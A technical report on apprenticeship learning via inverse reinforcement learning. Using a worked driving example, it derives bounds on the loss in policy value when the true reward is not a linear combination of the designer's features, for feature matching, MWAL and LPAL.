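# Apprenticeship learning when the true reward is not a combination of the features: bounds on the loss in policy value

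## Feature matching and the assumption behind its guarantee

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by observing an expert, without being told what the expert is trying to achieve. Driving is the standard example, because many people can drive well but hardly anyone could write a formula that scores driving. The classic methods only require the designer to list measurable quantities, called features, on which the score should depend. They then search for behaviour that collects the same long-run total of each feature as the expert's. If the true score is a weighted sum of the features, equal totals imply equal scores, even when the weights are unknown.

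The framework comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could both drive competently but did not trust themselves to specify a reward for "driving well". Their performance guarantee and most later ones depend on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features.

### A driving problem without a reward

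The setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in a partly random world. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. Normally it also has a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how good that state is. In apprenticeship learning, a true reward function R* exists, with values between −1 and 1, but the learner never observes it.

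In a driving example, a car can be in one of three states: the fast lane, the slow lane or the grass verge. It starts in the slow lane. Every second the driver steers towards one of the three, and the car always reaches it by the next second.

A policy π gives a probability for each action in each state. The expert here is a slightly careless driver. Every second, wherever the car is, the driver steers for the slow lane with probability 0.9 and for the grass with probability 0.1.

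To compare policies one adds up reward over time, and the convention is to count later rewards for less. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain, a smaller γ puts more emphasis on immediate reward, and any γ below 1 keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

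V(π) = E[ R*(s₀) + γR*(s₁) + γ²R*(s₂) + … ].

This report uses γ = 0.9 from here on, so the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10 and no policy can have a value above 10. The policy loss is the expert's value minus the learner's value, both under R*. It is negative when the learner does better than the expert.

Two more quantities describe a policy's behavior without using a reward. The occupancy x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. It sums to 1/(1−γ) over all states and actions. The careless driver is in the slow lane at second zero and for nine tenths of all later seconds, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 discounted visits. The remaining 0.9 discounted visits are to the grass, and none are to the fast lane.

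The other quantity is defined using features. A feature map φ assigns each state a vector of k numbers, which Abbeel and Ng take to lie between 0 and 1. The example has two features. "Speed" is 1 in the fast lane and ½ elsewhere, and "road" is 1 in either lane and 0 on the grass. The feature expectations μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of these numbers under policy π, or equivalently the sums of the features over states, weighted by occupancy. The name is a little misleading because these totals can be much larger than 1.

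| Policy | Speed total | Road total | Value if R* = 0.4·speed + 0.6·road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless expert | 5 | 9.1 | 7.46 |
| Stay in the slow lane | 5 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Move to the fast lane and stay | 9.5 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Move to the grass and stay | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |

### Why matching the totals is enough

The last column of the table applies when the true reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The feature span is the set of all rewards of the form w·φ, and a reward is realizable if it lies in that span and its weights are within a stated limit. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the true weights w* to sum to at most 1 (‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1), which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

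For a realizable reward, value is a function of feature expectations alone:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R*(s_t) ] = E[ Σ γ^t w*·φ(s_t) ] = w*·E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w*·μ(π).

Only the second equality uses realizability. The third follows from linearity of expectation and holds for any weights. In the example, the expert's value is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9.1 = 7.46. Weighting the reward of each state (1.0 in the fast lane, 0.8 in the slow lane, 0.2 on the grass) by the expert's visits gives the same value, 9.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 7.46.

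Now suppose that a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within Euclidean distance δ of the expert's, μ_E. Then

V(π_E) − V(π) = w*·(μ_E − μ(π))

≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ δ.

The first line applies the identity above to both policies. The second uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and the fact that ‖w*‖₂ ≤ ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1. So if the features match to within δ, the policy loss is at most δ, whatever the true weights are. The first line relies on realizability to replace R* with w*·φ, and the last step relies on the size limit on the weights. Swapping the two policies gives the same bound on how far the learner's value can exceed the expert's.

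The argument does not require the expert to perform well. Abbeel and Ng suggest thinking of the expert as optimal for R*, but say they do not require this. In their driving simulator, they successfully imitated a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible. The careless driver in the example achieves 2.34 units less value than the best policy, and the bound still applies.

The assumption is still in use. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) describes the linear-reward setting as common in the field, and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) makes a related assumption, that long-run values are linear in the features.

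### The Abbeel-Ng loop

We still need to find a policy that matches. There are far too many policies to check one by one, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a series of routine planning problems, each of which is to find the best policy for a known reward. It starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats the following steps.

1. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, on which the expert most outperforms the policies found so far. Formally, choose w to maximise the smallest of the margins w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)).
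2. If even this best margin is at most δ, stop.
3. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, work out its feature expectations, and add it to the collection.

Once the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within δ of the expert's. Following a mixture means drawing one policy at random at the start and keeping to it for the whole run. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy, so mixtures can reach any point in the convex hull of the collected feature expectations. A small quadratic program finds the probabilities that give the closest match to the expert, and the mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

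In the road example, the algorithm can start with the policy that moves to the fast lane, at (9.5, 10). The expert is at (5, 9.1), so the first weights point along (−4.5, −0.9), as if the driver disliked speed and, mildly, the road. The best policy for that reward moves onto the grass, at (5, 1). The closest mixture of the two policies, at (8.24, 7.48), is 3.6 from the expert, down from 4.6 for the first policy alone. The next weights therefore point along (−3.24, 1.62), against speed and in favour of the road, and the best policy for them stays in the slow lane, at (5, 10). A mixture of nine parts slow lane to one part grass then matches the expert's (5, 9.1) exactly.

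The final guess gave speed a negative weight, while the true weight in the table is +0.4. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, and the guarantee does not depend on it doing so. The mixture is worth 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 7.46, the same as the expert. But it drives differently, because one run in ten goes onto the grass and stays there, whereas the expert strays for a second or two at a time.

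Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after at most

O( k / ((1−γ)²δ²) · log( k / ((1−γ)δ) ) )

rounds. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, gives a simpler variant whose proof fits in a paragraph. Let μ̄_t be the plain average of the feature expectations of the first t policies, and let each new policy be the best one for the weights μ_E − μ̄_{t−1}. Expanding the square of the new distance gives

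t²‖μ̄_t − μ_E‖² − (t−1)²‖μ̄_{t−1} − μ_E‖² ≤ 2(t−1)(μ̄_{t−1} − μ_E)·(μ_t − μ_E) + k/(1−γ)².

The product on the right cannot be positive, because the new policy scores at least as well as the expert on the weights μ_E − μ̄_{t−1}. If we drop it and add the inequalities for t = 1 to T, nearly everything on the left cancels, leaving ‖μ̄_T − μ_E‖ ≤ √(k/T)/(1−γ). Matching within δ therefore takes at most k/((1−γ)²δ²) rounds, which removes the logarithmic factor. For two features, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the bound is 200 rounds.

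This proof does not use R*, so the loop converges to the expert's feature totals whether or not the reward is realizable. The assumption is needed only to draw a conclusion about value from the matched totals.

Later work has mostly made the search faster. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that Abbeel and Ng's simpler "projection" version of the loop is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for convex optimisation. With a modification that also takes weight away from unhelpful earlier policies, the number of rounds grows only as log(1/δ). Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, allow the planner to be inexact and replace δ² in the denominator of the bound with δ² minus the planner's error, so the error must stay below the square of the target accuracy. They keep the linear-reward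 assumption.

In practice the learner has to estimate μ_E from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k / (δ(1−γ))² · log(2k/p)

demonstrations suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − p. On the road, with δ = 1 and p = 0.05, this comes to about 1,750. The figure is a worst case, and their simulated driver learned each style from a single two-minute demonstration, although with no true reward specified they could judge those results only by eye and by comparing feature totals.

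### A game against the unknown weights

Matching has an obvious drawback: the copy of a bad driver is a bad driver. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced matching with a two-player zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy, possibly a mixture ψ. An adversary then picks the weights, which must be non-negative and sum to one, and does so to make the learner look as bad as possible next to the expert. The value of this game is

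v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

Since the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert, v* is also the largest margin by which a policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. It is never negative, because the learner could always play the expert's own policy and score zero.

By restricting the weights to non-negative values, the designer supplies the information that more of each feature is never worse. Features may now range from −1 to 1, so the designer enters a harmful quantity, such as collisions, with its sign reversed. Both features in the road example satisfy this condition. The fast-lane policy beats the careless expert by 4.5 on speed and 0.9 on road, and no policy can beat the expert by more than 0.9 on road, so v* = 0.9.

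The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which rules out writing it down in full. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights method due to Freund and Schapire and name the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. All features start with equal weight. In each of T rounds the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, compares its feature expectations with the expert's, and multiplies the weight of feature i by β raised to the power

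((1−γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

Because β is below 1, a feature on which the learner is ahead loses weight relative to one on which it lags, so the lagging feature counts for more in choosing the next policy. The algorithm outputs an equal mixture of all T policies. In the road example, every round returns the fast-lane policy because it is best for any non-negative weights.

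With enough rounds and demonstrations, MWAL guarantees with high probability that V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − δ. The number of rounds grows with ln k, against k or k log k for the matching algorithms. The proof ends with this chain:

V(ψ) − V(π_E) = w*·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) ≥ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) ≥ v* − δ.

The argument assumes realizability in two places. The equality requires R* = w*·φ, as in the matching proof. The first inequality requires w* to be one of the weight vectors available to the adversary, so the designer must have assigned every sign correctly. The last inequality is a property of the algorithm and holds for any reward.

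The bound limits how much worse than the expert the learner can be, but not how much better, whereas matching limits the difference in both directions. In the road example, the fast-lane policy beats the expert by 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.34, well above the guaranteed 0.9. Syed and Schapire also saw a learner outperform its expert in a driving simulator. The expert drove slowly and aimed for other cars and the grass. The projection algorithm reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions per second, while MWAL drove at medium speed and hit nothing.

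The advantage comes entirely from knowing the signs. A designer who is unsure about a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but Syed proves that an optimal policy for the game must then match the expert exactly on that feature. If every feature is included with its negative, v* falls to zero and MWAL goes back to mimicking the expert.

### The same game as a linear program

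Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solve the game in one step, by treating the occupancy itself as the unknown. Their algorithm, LPAL, chooses numbers x(s,a) ≥ 0 and a number B so as to make B as large as possible, subject to two sets of constraints. The first requires the learner's lead on every feature to be at least B:

B ≤ Σ φ_i(s,a) x(s,a) − μ_E,i for each feature i, summing over all s and a.

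(Features may depend on the action as well as the state, which changes nothing in the earlier arguments.) The second set, the Bellman flow constraints, makes sure that x describes something a policy can actually do. For each state s,

Σₐ x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s, P is the transition probability, and the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a′. In words, discounted visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. For the careless driver's grass the equation reads 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.1).

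Every x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy of some stationary policy, meaning a policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Dividing x(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s recovers that policy. Applying the same division to the occupancy of any mixture of policies gives a single stationary policy of equal value. For the nine-to-one mixture from the matching run, the resulting policy has the driver leave the slow lane for good with a probability of about 1.1 per cent each second.

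LPAL has the same guarantee as MWAL, and its proof uses realizability in the same two places. On a 128 × 128 grid, LPAL took 80 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took 308. Despite the equal guarantees, MWAL produced better policies on average when the expert cared only about speed and the true weights were drawn at random. Its policies had an average value of 9.83, compared with 8.84 for LPAL's and 8.25 for the expert's. Syed and colleagues attribute this to LPAL choosing poorly when several policies beat the expert, and they recommend MWAL for anyone who suspects that the expert is far from optimal.

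### When the reward is not quite a combination of the features

Suppose the driver also cares about quiet, which neither feature measures, and that the true reward is 0.9 in the fast lane, 0.8 in the slow lane and 0.4 on the grass. No weights reproduce these rewards. For any weight vector w, the residual ε(s) = R*(s) − w·φ(s) is the part of the true reward that the weighted features leave unexplained. With the old weights (0.4, 0.6), the residuals for the three states are −0.1, 0 and 0.2, in that order. With (0.6, 0.4), they are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

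The second choice is the best possible. Any combination of these two features gives the fast lane a reward equal to the slow lane's plus the grass's, while the true figures miss that equality by 0.3, and three errors that must make up 0.3 between them cannot all be smaller than 0.1. Syed and Schapire call this smallest achievable worst-case residual the representation error:

ε_R = min over allowed w of max over s of |R*(s) − w·φ(s)|.

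The allowed weights depend on the algorithm. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, while in Syed and Schapire's, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A reward is realizable if ε_R = 0. The learner cannot compute ε_R, because that would require knowing R*.

A designer can always make ε_R zero, at least up to the scale of the reward, by giving every state its own feature. But then k is the number of states, and the matching algorithm's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with k. Matching also then requires reproducing the expert's visits to every state. Syed notes that this is the position of an apprentice who knows essentially nothing about the reward. Most practical feature lists are much shorter and leave ε_R above zero, which adds an error term proportional to ε_R to both guarantees.

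## The error term that appears when the reward is outside the span

Abbeel and Ng discuss rewards outside the span of the features in two sentences at the end of their theoretical results. They write that if the true reward equals w*·φ(s) plus a residual ε(s), the learner does worse than the expert by no more than O(‖ε‖∞), where ‖ε‖∞ is the residual's largest absolute value over all states. They do not prove this bound or give the constant in the O(·).

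The full statement is easy to supply. Suppose the learner's policy π has feature expectations within Euclidean distance δ of the expert's. Then for every weight vector w, with residual ε = R* − w·φ,

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ‖w‖₂ δ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ).

If the residual is zero and the weights respect the usual limit, this is the old guarantee of a loss of at most δ.

### Splitting the gap in value

Write x(s) for a policy's discounted visits to state s, which is x(s,a) summed over actions. A policy's value is the reward of each state multiplied by x(s) and added up. Substituting w·φ + ε for R* gives

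V(π) = w·μ(π) + Σ x_π(s) ε(s),

and subtracting the learner's value from the expert's gives

V(π_E) − V(π) = w·(μ_E − μ(π)) + Σ (x_E(s) − x_π(s)) ε(s).

Both lines are equalities, so the decomposition is exact. The gap in value has a feature part and a residual part, and each needs its own bound.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the feature part by ‖w‖₂ δ, as in the realizable case. The residual part is at most ‖ε‖∞ times the sum of |x_E(s) − x_π(s)| over all states, because no ε(s) exceeds ‖ε‖∞ in absolute value. Both occupancies are non-negative and sum to 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most 2/(1−γ), with equality only if the two policies visit no state in common. Adding the two parts gives the bound ‖w‖₂ δ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ), which completes the proof. The proof also holds for mixtures of policies, whose occupancies are averages, and for residuals that depend on the action as well as the state.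 Swapping the two policies gives the same bound on how far the learner's value can exceed the expert's.

The driving example shows both parts. For the reward that includes quiet, the best-fitting weights are (0.6, 0.4), which leave a residual of −0.1 in the fast lane and 0.1 elsewhere. On the weighted features alone, the policy that moves to the fast lane and stays there beats the careless expert by 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 3.06. The residual favours the expert, who makes 8.1 more discounted visits to the slow lane and 0.9 more to the grass, each worth 0.1 more than the weighted features alone give. The fast-lane policy makes 9 discounted visits to the fast lane, each worth 0.1 less. The residual therefore reduces the fast-lane policy's lead by 1.8, to 1.26 (8.90 against 7.64).

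The bound on the residual part is 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2, so 1.8 is close to the worst case. The two cars are in the same place only during the first second, when both are in the slow lane.

A learner that matched this expert's feature totals exactly would lose no value, because with only three states, the two feature totals and the fixed sum of visits determine the whole occupancy. Realistic problems have far more states than features, and in some of them a learner that matches the feature totals exactly still loses almost the full bound of 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ).

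### The horizon factor inside the O(·)

The constant that Abbeel and Ng left out is 2/(1−γ), which depends on γ. It equals 20 at γ = 0.9, 200 at γ = 0.99 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999. Their gridworld experiments used γ = 0.99, where a residual of 0.02 in every state could lower the policy's value by 4 units.

When ‖ε‖∞ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the error term 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ) is 4. Whether that is a small loss depends on the range of possible values. At this γ, rewards between −1 and 1 produce values between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200, and 4 is 2 per cent of that. Multiplying every value by 1−γ turns it into an average reward per step, and on that scale the error term is 2‖ε‖∞ regardless of the horizon. Abbeel and Ng use the same rescaling when they plot the distance between learner and expert.

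Comparing the error term with the largest conceivable loss makes it look small, though, because the values of the available policies usually lie much closer together. Under the reward with quiet, values in the driving example run from 4.4 for moving to the grass and staying there to 8.9 for doing the same in the fast lane. An error term of 2 covers nearly half of that range. The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that the residual takes its largest value, with the least favourable sign, wherever the two policies differ. Finer measures of misfit relax this assumption.

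The proof does not depend on how the learner came to match the expert, so one can add the same term to the guarantee of any feature-matching algorithm without changing the algorithm. Recent statements of the guarantee tend to omit this term. Ambainis and Lim (2025) assume a linear reward, and allow for an inexact planner but not for a reward that the features cannot express. Gammelli and colleagues, in their 2026 textbook, write that close feature expectations guarantee comparable performance even if the recovered reward differs from the true one. This is correct if the true reward is in the span of the features, but otherwise the guarantee must also allow for an additional loss of up to 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ).

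### The full error budget for MWAL

Syed and Schapire noticed that Abbeel and Ng mention several sources of error in different places, and they gathered them all into one theorem for their own algorithm. It says that, with probability at least 1 − p, the mixture ψ returned by MWAL satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − Δ,

where

Δ = 3ε′ + 2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

The condition is that the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m are large enough:

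T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/p) / (ε′(1−γ))².

| Term | Where the error comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 3ε′ | Finite numbers of rounds and demonstrations | More of both |
| 2ε_F | Inexact feature expectations for the learner's own policies | More computation |
| ε_P | A planner that stops short of the best policy | More computation |
| 2ε_H | Demonstrations that end after H steps | Longer demonstrations |
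| 2ε_R/(1−γ) | A reward that the features cannot express | Better features |

The error from cutting demonstrations short, ε_H, is easy to reduce. The theorem requires H ≥ ln(1/(ε_H(1−γ)))/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 about 690 steps are enough to bring ε_H down to 0.1. But the representation error term does not depend on T, m or H, so Δ cannot fall below it, however much data or computation is used.

Suppose γ = 0.99, k = 10, ε_R = 0.02, p = 0.05 and ε_F = ε_P = ε_H = 0. The floor is 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4. With ε′ = 1, the total error is 7, and the theorem requires about 104,000 rounds and 120,000 demonstrations. The table shows how little the total error falls with a smaller ε′.

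| ε′ | Total error Δ | Rounds | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 104,000 | 120,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 414,000 | 479,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 10.4 million | 12.0 million |

Halving the representation error to 0.01, with the data and computation of the top row, reduces the total to 5.0. This is lower than the total in the middle row, which uses four times as many demonstrations, so a designer in this position would do better to spend the next month improving the features.

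This floor applies to the guaranteed bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But misfit of this kind is a bias, so more data does not remove it. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, show that the error due to misfit also persists with unlimited data in a related problem, predicting long-run values from logged data with linear features. The best achievable multiple of that error is 1 if the data cover every state and the learner can tell the states apart, but it can be arbitrarily large if the data miss part of the state space.

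### Wrong signs, wrong scale and certified improvement

In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the representation error ε_R can be large even when the reward lies inside the span of the features, because MWAL restricts both the signs and the sum of the weights.

The error is serious when the assumed sign of a feature's weight is wrong. Suppose the driver dislikes speed, and the true reward is −0.5·speed + 0.5·road. Abbeel and Ng's class contains this reward, so matching the expert would lose nothing. MWAL, run with the assumption that speed is good, still returns the fast-lane policy, whose value is 0.25 against the expert's 2.05. The theorem counts this mistake as representation error. Every allowed weight vector gives the fast lane a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0, so ε_R = 1. At γ = 0.9 the floor is then 20, which is as large as any loss could be, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

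Scale is a milder problem. If the original reward is halved to 0.2·speed + 0.3·road, the fast lane is worth 0.5 but the allowed weights still give it 1, so the theorem gives ε_R = 0.5 and a floor of 10. MWAL doesn't use R*, so it returns the same policy as before. One can remove the added error by applying the theorem to the doubled reward, where ε_R is zero, and halving the resulting bound. Rescaling also works when the true weights sum to more than 1, but it increases the other error terms. For weights that sum to 5, one applies the theorem to a fifth of the reward and multiplies the whole bound by 5, including those terms.

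Feature matching also has a scale problem. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that Abbeel and Ng's formalism has a hidden assumption, since its guarantee holds only if the features have the right scale. In the bound above, scale enters through ‖w‖₂ δ. If a designer records a feature in units that make its values 100 times smaller, its true weight is 100 times larger, and a mismatch of δ in that feature can lose 100 times as much value. One can count this as a larger weight or, if the limit on weights is strict, as a residual. A learner that matches the features exactly has δ = 0, so this problem does not affect it.

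The representation error ε_R also limits when MWAL can certify an improvement on the expert. Even with every other error at zero, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if v* exceeds 2ε_R/(1−γ). A designer can't compute ε_R, but can compute v* from the features and the demonstrations, and so can find the threshold that ε_R must stay below, (1−γ)v*/2. In the driving example v* = 0.9, so the features would have to fit the true reward to within 0.045 in every state. When the true reward includes quiet, they fit only to within 0.1. The guaranteed value is then 7.64 + 0.9 − 2 = 6.54, which is below the expert's 7.64, although the fast-lane policy achieves 8.90.

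The designer could guarantee a higher value without the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire also run MWAL without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero. The game value v* is then the largest value a policy can secure against the worst allowed weights, which is 9.5 in the road example. Their corollary again subtracts 2ε_R/(1−γ), but the split above gives half as much, because only the learner's occupancy multiplies the residual. Comparing the learner with an expert adds a second error term from the expert's occupancy. Without that term, the guaranteed value is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, above the careless driver's 7.64.

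A designer who does not trust the signs can add each feature's negative, as described earlier. Syed and Schapire also add a feature that is always zero, which lets the weights on the real features sum to less than 1. With both additions, the representation error is no larger than in Abbeel and Ng's class. The extra computation is modest because T depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. In the worked example, going from 10 features to 21 raises the number of rounds from 104,000 to 137,000. With these additions, however, v* is zero, so the designer no longer has any guarantee of improvement. The zero feature alone causes this, since the adversary can put all its weight there.

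### Why the number of features does not multiply the error

The bound for matching holds for all weight vectors at once, so it holds for the best one without anyone having to find it. The algorithm's final weights may be far from the best fit, as in the driving example, where they gave speed the wrong sign.

The misfit does not affect the search. In each round, the planner optimises a reward w·φ that it knows exactly and that lies in the span by construction, so the inner problem is always realizable, whatever the expert's true reward. The misfit enters only once, at the end, when the matched feature totals are converted into a statement about value. It therefore does not accumulate over the rounds, and the term 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ) does not depend on the number of features.

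The error bound is larger for learners that estimate rewards from experience. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a one-step problem with a very large number of actions. The learner can query an action to see its reward, and it knows k features that predict every reward to within ε. The paper shows that a learner can always find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2k)) of the best after roughly 4k log log k + 16 queries. For ε = 0.02 and ten features, the bound is about 0.22 after some 50 queries. For a thousand features it is about 1.8, which is useless for rewards between −1 and 1.

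Removing the √k is possible in principle but hopelessly expensive. For some feature maps, Lattimore and colleagues prove, getting within η of the best action takes at least

½ exp( (k−1)/8 · (ε/η)² )

queries. With a thousand features and η = 2ε this is about 18 trillion. Their construction, adapted from earlier work by Du and colleagues, gives the actions feature vectors of length 1 that are almost perpendicular to one another. Using one action's own feature vector as the weights then predicts a reward of 1 for that action and nearly 0 for all the others. So a reward of 1 on a single action and 0 elsewhere is within ε of linear, whichever action it is. The features say almost nothing about where the reward is, and the learner has to search for it.

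The dimension factor remains in problems with many steps. Given a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a policy whose value falls short of the best policy's by order ε√k/(1−γ)², where ε is now the error when the features approximate long-run action values. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers a learner that must explore in episodes of H steps without a simulator. If both the rewards and the transition probabilities are within ζ of linear, this error adds order ζkH² to the learned policy's shortfall, up to logarithmic factors.

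The factor arises because these learners extrapolate. They fit weights to the rewards they have seen and use those weights to predict the rewards of actions they have not tried, so small errors at the sampled actions can combine into a large error elsewhere. Feature matching does no such fitting because it never predicts a reward. The factor also disappears in ordinary supervised learning, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data and only the average error counts.

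Apprenticeship learning has an easier task, so we can't conclude that it is the more robust method in general. The basic analysis assumes known transition probabilities and compares the learner with the expert, whereas Lattimore et al. and Jin et al. compare their learners with the best possible policy. An apprenticeship learner is also given the expert's feature totals, which are a great deal of information.

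### Beating the demonstrator with an imperfect reward

The same error term turns up when the aim is to surpass the expert by learning a reward and optimising it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider a learned reward w·φ with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, where the features may be as elaborate as the activations of a neural network. The true reward is w·φ + ε. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy the learner ends up with. They prove that π̂ beats the demonstrator if

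V(π*) − V(demonstrator) > ‖μ(π*) − μ(π̂)‖∞ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ).

The left-hand side is the room for improvement. On the right are the largest gap in any one feature total between the learner and the best policy, and the familiar residual term. The proof is the split from above, applied to π* and π̂ instead of the expert and the learner. It shows that the learner's shortfall from the best policy is at most the right-hand side. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger, the learner must be ahead. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign in front of the residual term. The theorem and the preceding derivation have the correct plus.)

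An intermediate step in the derivation gives a slightly tighter error term, the difference between the residual's highest and lowest values, divided by 1−γ. This term is zero when the residual is the same in every state.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the road with the quiet reward, the best policy is to move to the fast lane and stay there, and the careless driver's policy is worth 1.26 less. A learner with the weights (0.6, 0.4) finds the best policy, so the feature gap is zero. The residual term is still 2, so the condition fails even though the learner's policy is optimal.

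For the same reason, it is hard to certify that the learned policy beats a good demonstrator. With γ = 0.99 and a residual of 0.02, the theorem can apply only if the demonstrator is at least 4 units short of optimal. Brown and colleagues conclude that work should focus on making the learned reward more accurate. Their method adds increasing amounts of noise to a copy of the demonstrator and fits a reward that ranks the noisier runs lower.

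### Letting a person choose among the policies

Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer could inspect the policies their loop collects and pick an acceptable one, instead of mixing them. They show that when the reward is realizable, at least one of these policies comes within δ of the expert.

Inspecting the policies in a mixture and choosing the best is at least as good as following the mixture, whatever the true reward. A mixture that follows policy π_i with probability λ_i has the value Σ λ_i V(π_i), which is an average of the individual values, so the best policy is worth at least as much. A person who picks the best policy by the true reward therefore gets the whole guarantee for the mixture, including the misfit term, and may do much better. When the reward includes quiet, the nine-to-one mixture of slow lane and grass that matches the careless expert is worth 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 4.4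 = 7.64. Anyone who watched the two policies would choose the slow lane, which is worth 8.0.

Choosing a policy from the mixture is also the only step where a person can use knowledge of the reward that the features lack. The person must be able to recognise good driving but doesn't need a formula for the reward. If they pick a policy worth η less than the best in the mixture, the guarantee weakens by at most η.

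The number of policies could be an obstacle, since MWAL's mixture in the worked example has 104,000 components, though many are possibly identical. But the limit of k + 1 policies applies here too, by Carathéodory's theorem, so a mixture of at most 11 policies can reproduce the original's ten feature totals. If the reward lies outside the span, the smaller mixture may have a different true value from the original, but the same lower bound holds for it and for its best policy because the feature expectations are unchanged. Replacing the original mixture with a single stationary policy of equal occupancy preserves its value under every reward but leaves the designer with only one policy.

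## Examples with identical feature totals and very different values

In the three-state driving example, matching the expert's feature totals left the learner only one possible occupancy, so the driver's unmeasured preference for quiet did no harm. Larger problems can allow several occupancies. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, calls feature matching ambiguous because several policies can have the same expected feature counts. These policies all have the same value if the true reward lies in the feature span, but their values can differ if it does not.

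When the true reward is not a combination of the features, the loss cannot exceed 2‖ε‖∞/(1−γ), but in very simple problems it can come very close to that limit. Abbeel and Ng write of a "graceful degradation of performance", while *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) says that the learner loses the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert. Both descriptions are accurate, because the loss is bounded but can still be nearly as large as the bound allows.

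### Two roads that look the same

A car starts at a fork, where one action takes it onto road A and the other onto road B. Both roads are absorbing states, so the car can never leave the one it takes. The designer has listed one feature, "on a road", which is 0 at the fork and 1 on both roads. The driver also cares about quiet, so the true reward per step is c on road A, which is quiet, −c on road B, which is noisy, and 0 at the fork. The expert takes road A.

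A car that takes either road spends step zero at the fork and every later step on the road. The discounted number of later steps is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. Both policies therefore have a feature total of 99, and they match exactly. Their values are

V(A) = cγ/(1−γ) and V(B) = −cγ/(1−γ),

so a learner that takes road B loses 2cγ/(1−γ). With c = 0.1, the two values are 9.9 and −9.9 and the loss is 19.8.

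The upper bound depends on how well the feature can fit the reward. A weight w leaves a residual of c − w on road A and −c − w on road B. The larger absolute residual is c + |w|, so the best weight is zero and the representation error is c. The bound is therefore 2c/(1−γ) = 20. The actual loss is γ times the bound, which is 0.2 less, because both cars spend step zero at the fork.

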